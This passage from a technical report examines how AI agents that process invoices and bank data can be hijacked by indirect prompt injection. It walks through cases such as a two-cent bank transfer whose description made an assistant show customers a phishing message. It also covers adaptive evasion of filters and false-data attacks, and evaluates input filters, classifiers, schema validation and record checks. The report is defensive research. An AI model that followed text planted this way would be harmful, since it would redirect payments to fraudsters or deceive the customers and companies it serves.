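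Counts also depend on the definition of prompt injection. Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion* argues that most of the hidden text security teams find is meant to defeat scanners and is not strictly injection. Sublime classes padding as "indirect" injection and an attack on a mailbox agent as "direct". The October invoice emails were indirect injection by NIST's definitions.

Criminals may also have little need for the technique yet. Smalley (2026) reports in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* that in early August 2026, Microsoft found a campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and asked accounts departments for payments of nearly $50,000. Microsoft (2026) describes a fake invoice and an invented email thread, both meant to deceive human readers.

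Attacks may go unrecorded because a successful one would leave little evidence. In the Northfield example, the agent's request looked valid, so the company would probably discover the loss only when the real Northfield asked for its money. Staff could easily attribute the loss to ordinary invoice fraud, particularly if nobody extracted the text of the original PDF. A biased CV score or a slanted summary might never be discovered.

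This argument is stronger for successful attacks than for attempted ones. Email security companies inspect messages in bulk, and if large numbers contained hidden instructions, some would probably have noticed. But these companies cannot normally see what a customer's agent does after a message arrives. Microsoft's detector also covered only one method of hiding text, and would miss a plainly visible request to change a bank account.

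Attack counts may be low partly because these agents are so new. Bertiger and Wescott did not expect many attacks until agents routinely managed mailboxes. That exposure is growing. According to TechRepublic's *Scammers Are Targeting AI Agents*, Microsoft counts almost a quarter of a million organisations that use agents built with Copilot Studio alone. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are also building tools for indirect injection.

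Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection. Sublime published its report on the invoice campaign on 26 October, five days after announcing a product feature against the same threat. Downey's description of email as an "operational fabric where humans and AI interact" had already appeared in Barracuda's June product launch, which Help Net Security's *Barracuda introduces AI-powered email security with automated threat response* (2026) covered. Aim Labs recommends its own guardrail against flaws like EchoLeak. These interests are a reason to trust a vendor's dated sample more than its forecast, and to give some weight to the Sublime and Mimecast staff who played the threat down. They do not make the cases false, and Microsoft did fix EchoLeak.

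Public evidence shows that criminals have begun using instructions aimed at AI agents in invoice fraud, but none of these cases includes a confirmed payment that an agent made as a result. This offers little reassurance to a company whose agent can change bank details without approval, because its losses might go uncounted.

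## Length limits, text cleaning and filters before the model

Ordinary software can shorten an invoice, clean up its text or hold it back before it reaches the model. These checks take little computing power and need no change to the model. They depend on properties of the text such as its length, characters and resemblance to known attacks, so they can miss a fraudulent request to change Northfield Paper's bank details if it matches an honest one in these respects.

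OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* includes sample code for several of these checks. The code rejects any text that contains a suspicious phrase and sends text with several risky keywords to a person. It then cleans the remaining text and cuts it off after 10,000 characters. OWASP wrote the sample mainly for typed requests, and parts of it work badly on invoices.

### Length limits on whole documents

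A length limit keeps costs down, because model providers usually charge by the token, and so helps with Unbounded Consumption (LLM06:2026). It also leaves less room for injection attacks that need a lot of text. Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* recommends length limits against "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the model at length to play a character without rules. Attackers can also split an instruction into pieces inside a long document. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that adaptive attacks succeeded 61.4% of the time on average when the instruction was split this way, compared with 32.8% when it was whole.

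A request to change a bank account, including the new account number, fits into about 100 characters. OWASP's 10,000-character limit therefore leaves about 9,900 characters for a normal-looking invoice. A 1,000-character limit would still have room for the request and would cut off many genuine invoices.

Even a 10,000-character limit is too short for some legitimate documents. Suppose a wholesaler sends an invoice with 200 lines of about 60 characters each, or 12,000 characters, with the total at the bottom. The sample code removes roughly the last 33 lines and the total, and adds no notice that text is missing. The model might add up the remaining lines and schedule a payment that is too small.

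Salesforce advises developers to leave data out of the prompt altogether if it fails a check. For an invoice agent, that would mean passing an overlong document to a clerk. This reduces automation but prevents the agent from making a payment based on a truncated invoice.

### Length limits on single fields

A company can set much tighter limits if it checks each field separately. An invoice number field might accept up to 20 letters and digits, and an amount field only digits and a decimal point. Neither field could hold a sentence about bank details. Some electronic invoices arrive divided into fields, but a PDF does not, so a program has to extract them first. If that program is the language model, it reads the whole document before the field limits apply.

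Free-text fields remain a problem because they are meant to carry ordinary language. Payment systems already limit the length of some of them for reasons unrelated to AI. In SEPA, the European system for euro transfers, the payer's free-text message can have up to 140 characters, according to EACT, the association of European corporate treasurers. The payments company Equals Money allows 25 characters for SEPA references and 18 for Faster Payments in Britain, and cuts off anything longer. A German account number in international format has 22 characters, so it does not fit within the 18-character limit, while a 140-character message has room for the number and a request.

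Field limits also apply to one record at a time, but an agent may read many records together. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how researchers got around the 140-character limit at their own business bank with two one-cent transfers. In the recorded demonstration, the customer's question repeated some of the instructions, so the transfers alone might not have been enough. The bank fixed the flaw two days after the researchers reported it.

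### The two-cent transfer at Bunq

A fuller public case concerns Bunq, a Dutch digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Its app includes an AI assistant that answers questions about a customer's account. Vissers and Van hamme, of the security company Blue41, published the case on 29 April 2026 after helping the bank fix the problem.

The attack began with a €0.02 transfer to a customer's account, with an injection in the description field. Nothing happened until the customer asked the assistant an ordinary question about recent transactions. The assistant's software then fetched the records, including the transfer, and put them in the context window. The model followed the injected text and showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

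This message appeared inside the bank's own app, and the assistant could add real details from the customer's account to make it more convincing. The attacker did not need to access the customer's phone or persuade the customer to open anything. It was a controlled demonstration, and Vissers and Van hamme report no real victims.

According to *Payment*, a page in bunq's developer documentation, a payment description can have up to 140 characters when the money goes to another bank and up to 9,000 when it goes to another bunq account. Vissers and Van hamme do not state how long their text was or which kind of account sent it, so it is unclear whether a 140-character limit would have stopped the attack.

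Blue41's tests on Bunq show how a filter can fail. Bunq already had guardrails (filters and similar checks around the model), and they caught a crude injection with high confidence. The injection that succeeded was in a transaction description, contained no stock attack phrase and resembled ordinary transaction data. The description gave little sign of an attack when read by itself, and it became harmful only when the model read it while answering a customer.

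Vissers and Van hamme discussed several remedies with the bank, including restrictions on links in the assistant's replies, and then confirmed that the bank's changes had fixed the flaw. They also advise leaving a field out of the context window when the task does not need it. An invoice agent checking whether the company has paid Northfield may need only the date, amount and invoice number of each transfer. If the software omits the description, no text in that field can influence the model. Omitting a field is more reliable than any filter, but it works only for text the agent does not need.

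Blue41 argues in its article that filters are not enough and recommends monitoring how AI agents behave. It sells software that does this, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the bank's guardrails did fail in the test.

### Cleaning the text

Text cleaning removes or standardises characters before a filter or the model reads them. A common step, Unicode normalisation, converts different versions of a character to a single form. The NFKC standard, for instance, turns the wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting into ordinary ones. A filter then needs only one version of each word. Arcjet's *AI agent security*, a vendor's guide, recommends this step so that an attack cannot use an unusual encoding to get past the classifier that follows.

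Normalisation does not merge letters that merely look alike, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Software can compare text against a list of lookalikes, but it must then allow for genuine Russian or Greek names. Normalisation can also damage an invoice. NFKC turns "1½ hours" into "11⁄2 hours", which a model could easily read as eleven halves. A company can avoid this by giving the filter the normalised copy and the agent the original numbers.

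The sample code in OWASP's cheat sheet has similar side effects. It reduces every run of spaces and line breaks to one space, so the rows of an invoice table run together. It also replaces any run of four or more identical characters with one, so an amount written as 10000 becomes 10 and an account number containing 0000 loses three digits. These rules may be harmless in a chat message, but they can change the payment when applied to an invoice.

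Removing invisible content is usually safer. Software can delete invisible characters, text in the background colour and text on hidden layers. A few invisible characters have legitimate uses, for example in Persian and in some emoji, so a company with suppliers in many countries needs exceptions. For PDFs, the software can also turn each page into an image and extract the text from the image, so the model receives something closer to what a clerk would see.

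The software has to remove hidden text, not just the formatting that hides it, because models in Khodayari and colleagues' tests followed more injections in plain text. Invisible characters are not always a sign of an attack. The surge in Microsoft's detections, for example, came from senders evading spam filters. Deleting these characters rarely does any damage, whereas rejecting every email that contains them would also block harmless ones. But cleaning does not remove a visible sentence that asks for Northfield's bank details to be changed.

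Some developers also add text around a document. OWASP's sample labels the document as data in a heading and adds a warning not to follow instructions inside it. David C accepts that marking outside content this way can make injection harder, but Goodside's tests of GPT-3 showed that it does not guarantee protection.

### Blocking known phrases

A phrase filter, or deny-list, rejects text containing expressions common in attacks. OWASP's sample has four patterns, including one for commands to disregard earlier instructions. It also lists six words, including "override", "delete" and "system", and checks for scrambled spellings of them by comparing a word's length, its first and last letters, and the letters in between.

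The comparison also matches correctly spelled words, so the code flags every text that contains "system". It would reject an invoice for an alarm system, even though nothing in the invoice resembles an attack.

A better list would avoid that mistake, but it could still contain only some of the endless ways to rephrase an instruction. For this reason, David C advises companies to be wary of blocking "known bad" content and of products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. A fraudulent request to update a supplier's account needs none of the usual attack phrases, and honest suppliers use the same words when they change banks.

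In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a simple detector made of keywords and text patterns. It caught 3.5% of the attacks in the main test set and flagged 22.9% of 1,472 harmless prompts, chosen because they discussed security, instructions or similar subjects. Those prompts are much harder to classify than ordinary invoices, so the 22.9% figure does not predict how many invoices the filter would block. Together, the results still show that a filter can interfere with legitimate work even when it misses nearly every attack.

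### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples labelled as attacks or harmless text. It gives each new text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the software flags the text if the score reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless texts. The detection rate is the share of attacks flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts flagged.

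In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 injection detectors on text that agents receive from their tools. To obtain harmless examples, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each benchmark task without a language model and recorded the results. Liu then inserted published attacks and repeated the calls. The three benchmarks were AgentDojo, which simulates work with email, travel, banking and chat; τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline; and BIPIA, which places attacks in emails, tables and answers about code.

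The first three columns of figures below give the detection rate when the false-alarm rate on that benchmark is 1%. The last column gives false alarms at each detector's default setting.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
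| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 29.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 30.1% |

A company that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would have got the best detector on that test but one of the worst on another. Liu attributed the high score to PIGuard's training data, which included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. The training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used on τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results containing those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those containing the other nine, so training on the wording of an attack did not help when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, which was trained on text similar to tool results, did best on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks.

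Detectors also flagged harmless business text. PIGuard gave its highest score, 1.00, to a short message confirming that software had updated a password. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails, but its false alarms on tool results would have stopped 69.1% of AgentDojo tasks. A low false-alarm rate on ordinary prose therefore does not reliably predict how a detector will treat supplier records. Liu recommends testing detectors on the agent's own tool results and checking what data the detectors were trained on.

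Liu cut PIGuard's false alarm rate on AgentDojo records from 20.0% to 6.7% at the default threshold just by removing the field names, with almost no change in detection. At the stricter threshold needed for a 1% false alarm rate, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of attacks.

Many detectors can process only 512 tokens at once, which is about 2,000 characters of English, or a fifth of OWASP's 10,000-character limit. Some ignore anything after the first 512, so the company has to split long documents and check every part. Each part adds another chance of a false alarm. If each part had an independent 1% chance, 4.9% of harmless five-part documents would be flagged at least once.

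Shire and Kim found that extra training nearly eliminated a detector's false alarms in one test but barely reduced them in another. Their best detector scored 0.988 out of 1 on a combined measure of detection and precision on ordinary test data. It still flagged 31.4% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections, and 48.1% of similar prompts written for the benchmark. Retraining it with 419 extra harmless examples cut the rate to 0.1% on the benchmark's own prompts, but only to 31.0% on the public ones.

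The rate of false alarms also varied with a document's subject. Two other detectors in the same study flagged about 1% of harmless financial texts but about 25% of legal ones, although one detector's rate for legal texts varied widely between training runs. A company whose suppliers attach long contract terms to their invoices should include those attachments in its tests.

### A worked example with rare attacks

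Even a detector with low error rates produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the company processes 50,000 documents a month, of which 5 (an assumed figure) contain hostile instructions. Its detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless documents.

| | Documents a month | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 49,995 | about 500 | about 49,495 |
| Hostile | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |

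Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula for precision, which is the share of flags that are correct:

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of documents that are hostile, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. In this example π is 0.0001, D is 0.95 and F is 0.01, so precision is about 0.0094. Fewer than 1% of flags are correct, and a clerk would review about 105 honest documents for every hostile one.

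If each review takes five minutes, 500 false alarms take up about 42 hours a month, roughly one employee's working week. Rejecting flagged documents automatically would save that time, but about 500 legitimate documents a month would go unprocessed. The filter may flag the same suppliers' documents repeatedly, because false alarms depend partly on a document's format and wording. Exempting a supplier from the filter would prevent this, but would also exempt fraudulent invoices in the supplier's name.

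At a 95% detection rate, the detector misses about 3 of 60 attacks a year. Some of those would still fail, because the model might ignore the instruction or a later check might stop the payment. But 95% is a generous assumption. At the 82.2% that Horizon-Labs reached on AgentDojo, about 11 attacks a year would get through, and at PIGuard's 2.1%, about 59 would.

Measured results show the same effect. Shire and Kim calculated that their best detector would have a precision of 89.3% if one input in ten were an attack, but 7.0% if one in a thousand were. Abbasi and colleagues studied detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls after it has finished. At an attack rate of 2%, one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. In the invoice example, the attack rate is 200 times lower.

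### Attackers who revise their text

The estimate of 3 missed attacks a year assumes that each hostile document has the same 5% chance of getting through. That may be reasonable for mass emails that reuse an old template, but an adaptive attacker keeps changing the text until a version passes. If 20 versions each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

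Benchmarks with fixed attacks do not measure this. Liu used only published attacks and so describes the detection rates as upper bounds. Zhan and colleagues tested adaptive attacks against eight published defences for agents, and all eight failed more than half the time, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on one small model. The highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The choice of cases may explain part of that increase, because the fixed tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used 40 already known to be vulnerable. These studies measured whether the agent carried out the attack, and not all their defences were input filters, so the percentages do not translate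 directly into the share of malicious invoices a filter would miss.

Companies can slow an attacker's experiments by limiting how many messages each sender can submit. OWASP calculates that an attack needing 10,000 attempts would take about 167 hours at one attempt a minute, which gives the company time to notice. The limit works only if the attacker has to experiment on the company's own system. Liu took most of the tested detectors from a public download site, and anyone can run such a detector privately as often as they like.

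A detector with fixed settings gives the same text the same score every time, so an attacker who finds a text that passes can reuse it with a close to 100% chance of getting through, whatever the detector's average detection rate. If all 5 hostile documents in the example contained that text, the company would miss 5 attacks a month instead of one every four months, and its clerks would still have about 500 honest documents to review.

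## Schema validation after the model

Some hostile documents will get past every filter, so a company also needs to check what the model writes after reading them. Schema validation automatically checks that the output has the required fields, types and permitted values. OWASP lists the failure to check output as a separate risk, Improper Output Handling (LLM10:2026). A schema can keep a hijacked model from sending arbitrary commands to the payment software, but it cannot verify that Northfield Paper uses the bank account in the output.

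### JSON Schema and constrained decoding

JSON is a common text format that stores data as named fields with values, and JSON Schema is a language for specifying which fields a piece of JSON must have and what each may contain. OpenAI first offered a JSON mode in 2023, which made models produce valid JSON but did not enforce a particular set of fields. Its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced a version that follows the developer's schema. Other providers now offer the same feature. Google's *Structured outputs* recommends it for extracting names and dates from text and for preparing inputs to tools, and an invoice agent does both.

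Most of these systems use constrained decoding, in which software works out which tokens the schema permits next and sets the probability of all others to zero. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes how one such program, Outlines, converts the schema into a finite state machine, which is a map of the possible positions in the format and the tokens that can follow each one.

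Suppose the model has reached a field whose permitted values are "approve", "hold" and "reject". An instruction in the invoice has pushed it towards writing a sentence there, so tokens that would begin a sentence have 90% of the probability. "Approve" has 6%, "hold" 3% and "reject" 1%. The software removes the sentence tokens and rescales the rest, which leaves "approve" with 60%, "hold" with 30% and "reject" with 10%. The output will fit the format, but the invoice has still influenced which word the model writes.

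Constrained decoding can also hide a warning sign. If the company had let the model write freely and validated the text afterwards, validation would have failed because the output was a sentence instead of a single word, and someone might have looked at the invoice. With constrained decoding, the output fit the schema, so there was no error to investigate.

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that the format rules apply to the model's final output and not to the reasoning before it. An injected prompt can therefore change the model's plan during that reasoning, and the final output can still match the schema.

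### A schema for the invoice agent

The example company could have the model fill in one form for each invoice, with this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "supplier_number": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{6}$" },
    "bank_account": { "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{2}[A-Z0-9]{11,30}$" },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0.01 },
    "due_date": { "type": "string", "format": "date" },
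    "decision": { "enum": ["approve", "hold", "reject"] },
    "note": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200 }
  },
  "required": ["supplier_number", "bank_account", "amount",
               "due_date", "decision", "note"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The patterns require six digits for a supplier number and the general shape of an international account number. The last line forbids any field that is not on the list. For Northfield's genuine invoice, the model might produce this:

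```json
{
  "supplier_number": "204518",
  "bank_account": "DE89370400440532013000",
  "amount": 1840.00,
  "due_date": "2027-01-04",
  "decision": "approve",
  "note": "40 boxes of paper, same price as the open order."
}
```

In the simplest version of this design, the software saves the account number to the supplier's record if it differs from the one on file, and then pays every invoice marked "approve". The note goes to a second model, which writes the email to the supplier.

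Some providers will not enforce the whole schema. Anthropic does not support minimum values or maximum text lengths, and returns an error if a request includes them. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS platform for running models, has the same restrictions. With either provider, the company would have to leave the 200-character limit out of the request and check the length in its own code. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained-decoding systems on 10,000 real schemas and found gaps in their schema support too.

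A reply can break even a supported schema rule. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that the reply may not match the schema if the model refuses a request or runs out of tokens partway through. Anthropic lists the same two exceptions and adds that a value from a fixed list may come back with different capitalisation, mostly when the value has several words. Software that paid every invoice except those marked exactly "hold" or "reject" would pay one marked "Hold". It is safer to pay only invoices marked exactly "approve" and send the rest to a clerk.

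### What the schema stops and what it passes

| What a hijacked model tries to write | Does the check stop it? | Reason or result |
|---|---|---|
| An extra field with a second recipient | Yes | The schema permits six fields |
| A command in the due date field | Yes | Only a calendar date fits |
| A call to a tool that the company never defined | Yes, with strict tool calls | The tool's name is not on the list |
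| The attacker's real account number | No | The software saves it and pays the attacker |
| "Approve" in place of "hold" | No | The software releases the payment |
| A note containing an instruction | No | The model that writes emails reads it |

The form above governs only the model's written answer, so the row on tools depends on a separate setting. With Anthropic's strict tool use, the tool's name and inputs must match the developer's definition. The model cannot invent a tool for deleting suppliers or add an account number to the payment tool's inputs. It can still use any defined tool, including the one that changes bank details.

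The first three rows are a real gain. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends fixed schemas between an agent's steps because they block free-form text that could carry instructions from one step to the next. It says that structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk from untrusted text but do not remove it. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* reports a similar limit for ordinary errors. Constrained decoding eliminates broken formats, but errors in meaning remain, to an extent that depends on the model.

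### What the IBAN checksum can detect

An IBAN, the international format for a bank account number, contains two check digits after the country code. Software can use them to test the number without contacting a bank. For DE89 3704 0044 0532 0130 00, a German number often used as an example, the test has these steps:

1. Move the first four characters to the end, which gives 370400440532013000DE89.
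2. Replace each letter with a number, counting from A = 10. D becomes 13 and E becomes 14, which gives 370400440532013000131489.
3. Divide by 97. The remainder must be 1, and here it is.

If a clerk types 1 in place of the final 0, the remainder becomes 28 and the software rejects the number. The test catches every single-digit error, because such an error changes the long number by a digit from 1 to 9 multiplied by a power of ten, which is never divisible by 97. The test also catches any swap of two neighbouring digits. A number made up of random digits would pass about once in 97 attempts.

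A fraudster's account number always passes the checksum, because the bank that opened the account calculated the check digits correctly. The checksum tests only whether the digits are consistent with each other, so it can't show who owns the account. Neither can the schema's other format rules, which test whether a date is possible and whether an amount is a number.

### Whether a value is true and who may set it

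Before a company acts on each value, it has to check that the value is well formed, that it is true, and that it came from a source entitled to set it. The schema checks the first, but the other two need information from outside the invoice.

A value can be true even when its source isn't entitled to set it. Suppose Northfield really does change banks and prints its new account number on an invoice. The number is correct, but an invoice should not be able to change where the money goes, since anyone can produce one that looks the same. The company should hold the payment until an employee has confirmed the change, for example by calling a number already on file. An entitled source can also be wrong, as when that employee mistypes the new account number.

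| Field | Well formed | True | Entitled to set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier number | Six digits | Belongs to the company named on the invoice | Staff who register suppliers |
| Bank account | Passes the IBAN checksum | Belongs to that supplier | Staff who confirm bank changes |
| Amount | A positive number | Agrees with the order and the delivery | The buyer who placed the order |
| Due date | A calendar date | Agrees with the payment terms | The contract |
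| Decision | One of three words | The other checks support it | The company's payment rules |
| Note | Up to 200 characters | No automatic test | Nobody, so no software should act on it |

### Checks against business records

The company's own records already contain most of the data needed to check the model's output. A supplier master file lists the approved suppliers with their bank accounts, contact details and payment terms. The payment software can always take the account from this file, use the account on the invoice only for comparison, and hold the payment if the two differ.

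This arrangement works only if incoming documents cannot change the master file. At the example company, a hijacked agent could overwrite the account on file, so the company has to remove the agent's write permission, or at least require an employee to approve every change.

To check the amount, software uses three-way matching, which compares the invoice with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record. Northfield's order was for 40 boxes at €46 each. If the warehouse counted 40 boxes, the match supports a payment of €1,840. If it counted 38, the company owes €1,748, and the software holds the invoice because of the €92 difference. The software must also subtract what the company has already paid on the order, or a second invoice for the same boxes would match.

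Many companies would allow a small difference for freight or rounding, and a 2% tolerance would let an attacker add up to €36.80 to this invoice. Matching is also weaker for services such as consulting, because there is no warehouse count to compare with the invoice. It does not check the bank account either, so a forged invoice that copies the details of a real order would match. If the account comes from the master file, though, the forgery can only cause a payment to the real Northfield for paper it delivered.

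Ordinary code should make these comparisons, because if the model looked up the order and reported that everything matched, the text of the invoice could influence that report.

Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, tested an automated check of whether a value comes from an entitled source. Their software keeps a list of addresses and accounts that read-only tools have returned in typed fields, such as the recipient of a past transaction. It collects these directly from the tools before the model reads anything. When the agent tries to send money or data, the destination normally has to be on the list or in the user's own request. An account number in the body of an email is not added to the list, however persuasive the surrounding text.

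Lim and colleagues ran a standard injection attack 2,847 times on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, with three fairly small models. Without a defence, the attacks sent something to the attacker's chosen target 30.5% of the time on average. With the SPILLWAY defence, none did, and the share of tasks the agents completed when not under attack fell only from 54.0% to 52.2%. A stronger set of attacks, written by a model trained for the purpose, succeeded 56.8% of the time without a defence and 0.6% of the time with SPILLWAY.

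SPILLWAY rejects a destination that also appears in untrusted free text, even if it is on the list, unless an exception applies. Legitimate invoices print the supplier's account number, so an agent that paid by account number would often trigger this rule. One exception lets a second model overrule some rejections. When Lim and colleagues switched off the step that removes suspicious text, this model approved a transfer to the attacker's account because the user's task was to pay a bill.

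The list is also only as reliable as the fields it draws on. An email's sender address is a typed field, but an outsider chose it. It may be reasonable to reply to that address, but the address gives no authority over a supplier's bank details.

### How much influence remains

An attacker can convey at most log₂(N) bits of information through a field with N possible values, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The three-way decision carries at most log₂(3), or about 1.6 bits. A 200-character note written with 64 permitted symbols carries up to 200 × log₂(64) = 1,200 bits.

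| Field | Possible values | Maximum bits |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 3 | 1.6 |
| Due date within 90 days | 90 | 6.5 |
| Supplier number | 1 million | 19.9 |
| Amount up to €10,000, in cents | 1 million | 19.9 |
| German bank account | 10¹⁸ | 59.8 |
| Note | 64²⁰⁰ | 1,200 |

The note accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total. The schema limits only its length, so the note could hold even more without a separate rule on which characters are allowed. If all of Unicode were allowed, 200 characters could carry about 4,000 bits, some of them in characters invisible to a clerk. A request to change a bank account takes about 100 characters, so it fits in the note.

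The checks against business records reduce how much information the other fields can carry from the invoice. If the account comes from the master file and the due date from the contract, the invoice contributes nothing to either. If only 300 suppliers have open orders, the supplier number carries at most 8.2 bits instead of 19.9.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) builds such limits into an agent's security rules. Software labels each value with its origin and type, and ranks the types by how much information they can hold. Yes-or-no values rank lowest, then choices from a fixed list, then free text. A rule may then let an untrusted yes-or-no answer affect an important action, because the answer can carry at most one bit of information from outside text.

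That limit is much less reassuring for a payment. The supplier, account and amount are already set by the time the model writes "approve", so its output determines only whether the money is sent. That takes one bit, whether the invoice is for €1,840 or €184,000. Bits measure how many alternatives an attacker can choose between, not how much damage each one would do to the company. A 1,200-bit note that stays in an archive may do no damage.

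The company can limit the damage from a manipulated decision field by letting the model's answer add a hold to a payment but never remove one. Software would release a payment only when the account, order and delivery checks all pass. An attacker who controlled the answer could then delay payments, but could not release one that had failed a check.

The note is easier to deal with, because the company could replace it with a choice from eight fixed reasons, such as "price differs" or "no open order". This would cut the channel from 1,200 bits to 3. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, tested this approach in agents where one model reads the untrusted text and another chooses the actions. Only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list could pass between the models. In the shopping agent, for example,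 each customer review became two scores from 0 to 10.

| Agent | Attack success, before and after | Tasks completed without attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The bug-fixing agent lost about a third of its successes because bug descriptions depend on ordinary language. Routine invoices are more like scheduling meetings, since the agent mostly needs a few numbers and dates. A disputed invoice with a long explanation from the supplier is more like a bug report. Jacob and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not prevent deception. A false review can still produce a high score, just as a false invoice can still produce a plausible amount.

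### Parsing tool results into fixed fields

The schema described so far applies to the model's final output. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) applies a similar idea to tool results. Before a tool runs, the model lists the data it expects, the format of each value and any limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. When the result arrives, a separate call to the model extracts only those values, and the agent never receives the rest. For example, an agent that needs an email address receives it without the comments field stored beside it.

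Some tasks need a whole block of text, such as an email to summarise. For these, Yu and colleagues give the text to a model and check whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, the model removes the words that triggered the call before the agent sees the text.

They tested both steps together on AgentDojo, with three published attacks. These are the results for the strongest attack when parsing came first:

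| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Tasks completed without attack, undefended | Tasks completed without attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| llama-3.1-70b | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| qwen3-32b | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

The defence nearly eliminated these attacks, but the agents completed 22 to 46% fewer tasks when nobody was attacking. Often the checking step mistook normal data for a trigger and deleted something the task needed. Parsing alone let more attacks through, but the agents completed more tasks, including 63.9% for qwen3-32b. The tests used a fixed set of attacks, so the results do not cover an attacker who adapts to the parser, which is itself a model reading hostile text.

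Yu and colleagues describe a further weakness that matters more for payments. If a user asks the agent to pay a doctor and the retrieved text gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's, the parser extracts that address and the money goes to the attacker. Validation does not catch this because the address has the right format and the agent uses only the tool it was supposed to use. Their benchmark concentrates on unauthorised tool calls, so the low attack rates do not measure this kind of fraud.

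### False data without an instruction

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured a related problem in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. In their attacks, the agent mistakes an outsider's text for trusted data, such as a sender's name or the result of an earlier step. It then continues the user's task using the false values.

One study compared 108 attacks that used false data with 935 ordinary instruction attacks, using an agent built on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. With no defence beyond the model's own training, the instruction attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and the false-data attacks 49.1%. The filter Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the instruction attacks (34.9%) but none of the 108 that used false data. A second tool, which checks whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, allowed 94 of those 108. This is to be expected, since the false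 data contained no command to detect and the agent was still doing its assigned job.

Attacks using false data succeeded 22.2% to 50.0% of the time under every defence except the strictest form of data-flow tracking, which reduced the rate to 0%. In data-flow tracking, software records where each value came from and restricts how the agent may use it. Choi and colleagues caution that the rules for such tracking are difficult to write and that it often makes agents less useful.

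OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks the company sees increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false stories. The invoice emails of October 2026 combined a hidden instruction with invented reply chains, which can do harm on their own. If the agent's schema had a yes-or-no field for a manager's approval, a model misled by the forged thread would write "true", and the value would pass validation. The software should look for the approval in the purchasing system, where the manager must log in to give it.

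## How well current models resist injected instructions

Schema and record checks take effect after the model has read a hostile invoice. Developers also try to stop the model from obeying the invoice, by marking which text is data or training the model to ignore commands in that data. Early versions of these defences worked well against known attacks but poorly once attackers adapted. Models released in 2026 resist much better, but results for a single model can range from 0% to 79%, depending on the task and the number of attempts.

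### Marking which text is data

The simplest method is to put a delimiter, such as a line of unusual characters, before and after the invoice, and to state in the system prompt that everything between the delimiters is data. A sender who knows the delimiter can imitate it, so careful developers generate a new random one for each document.

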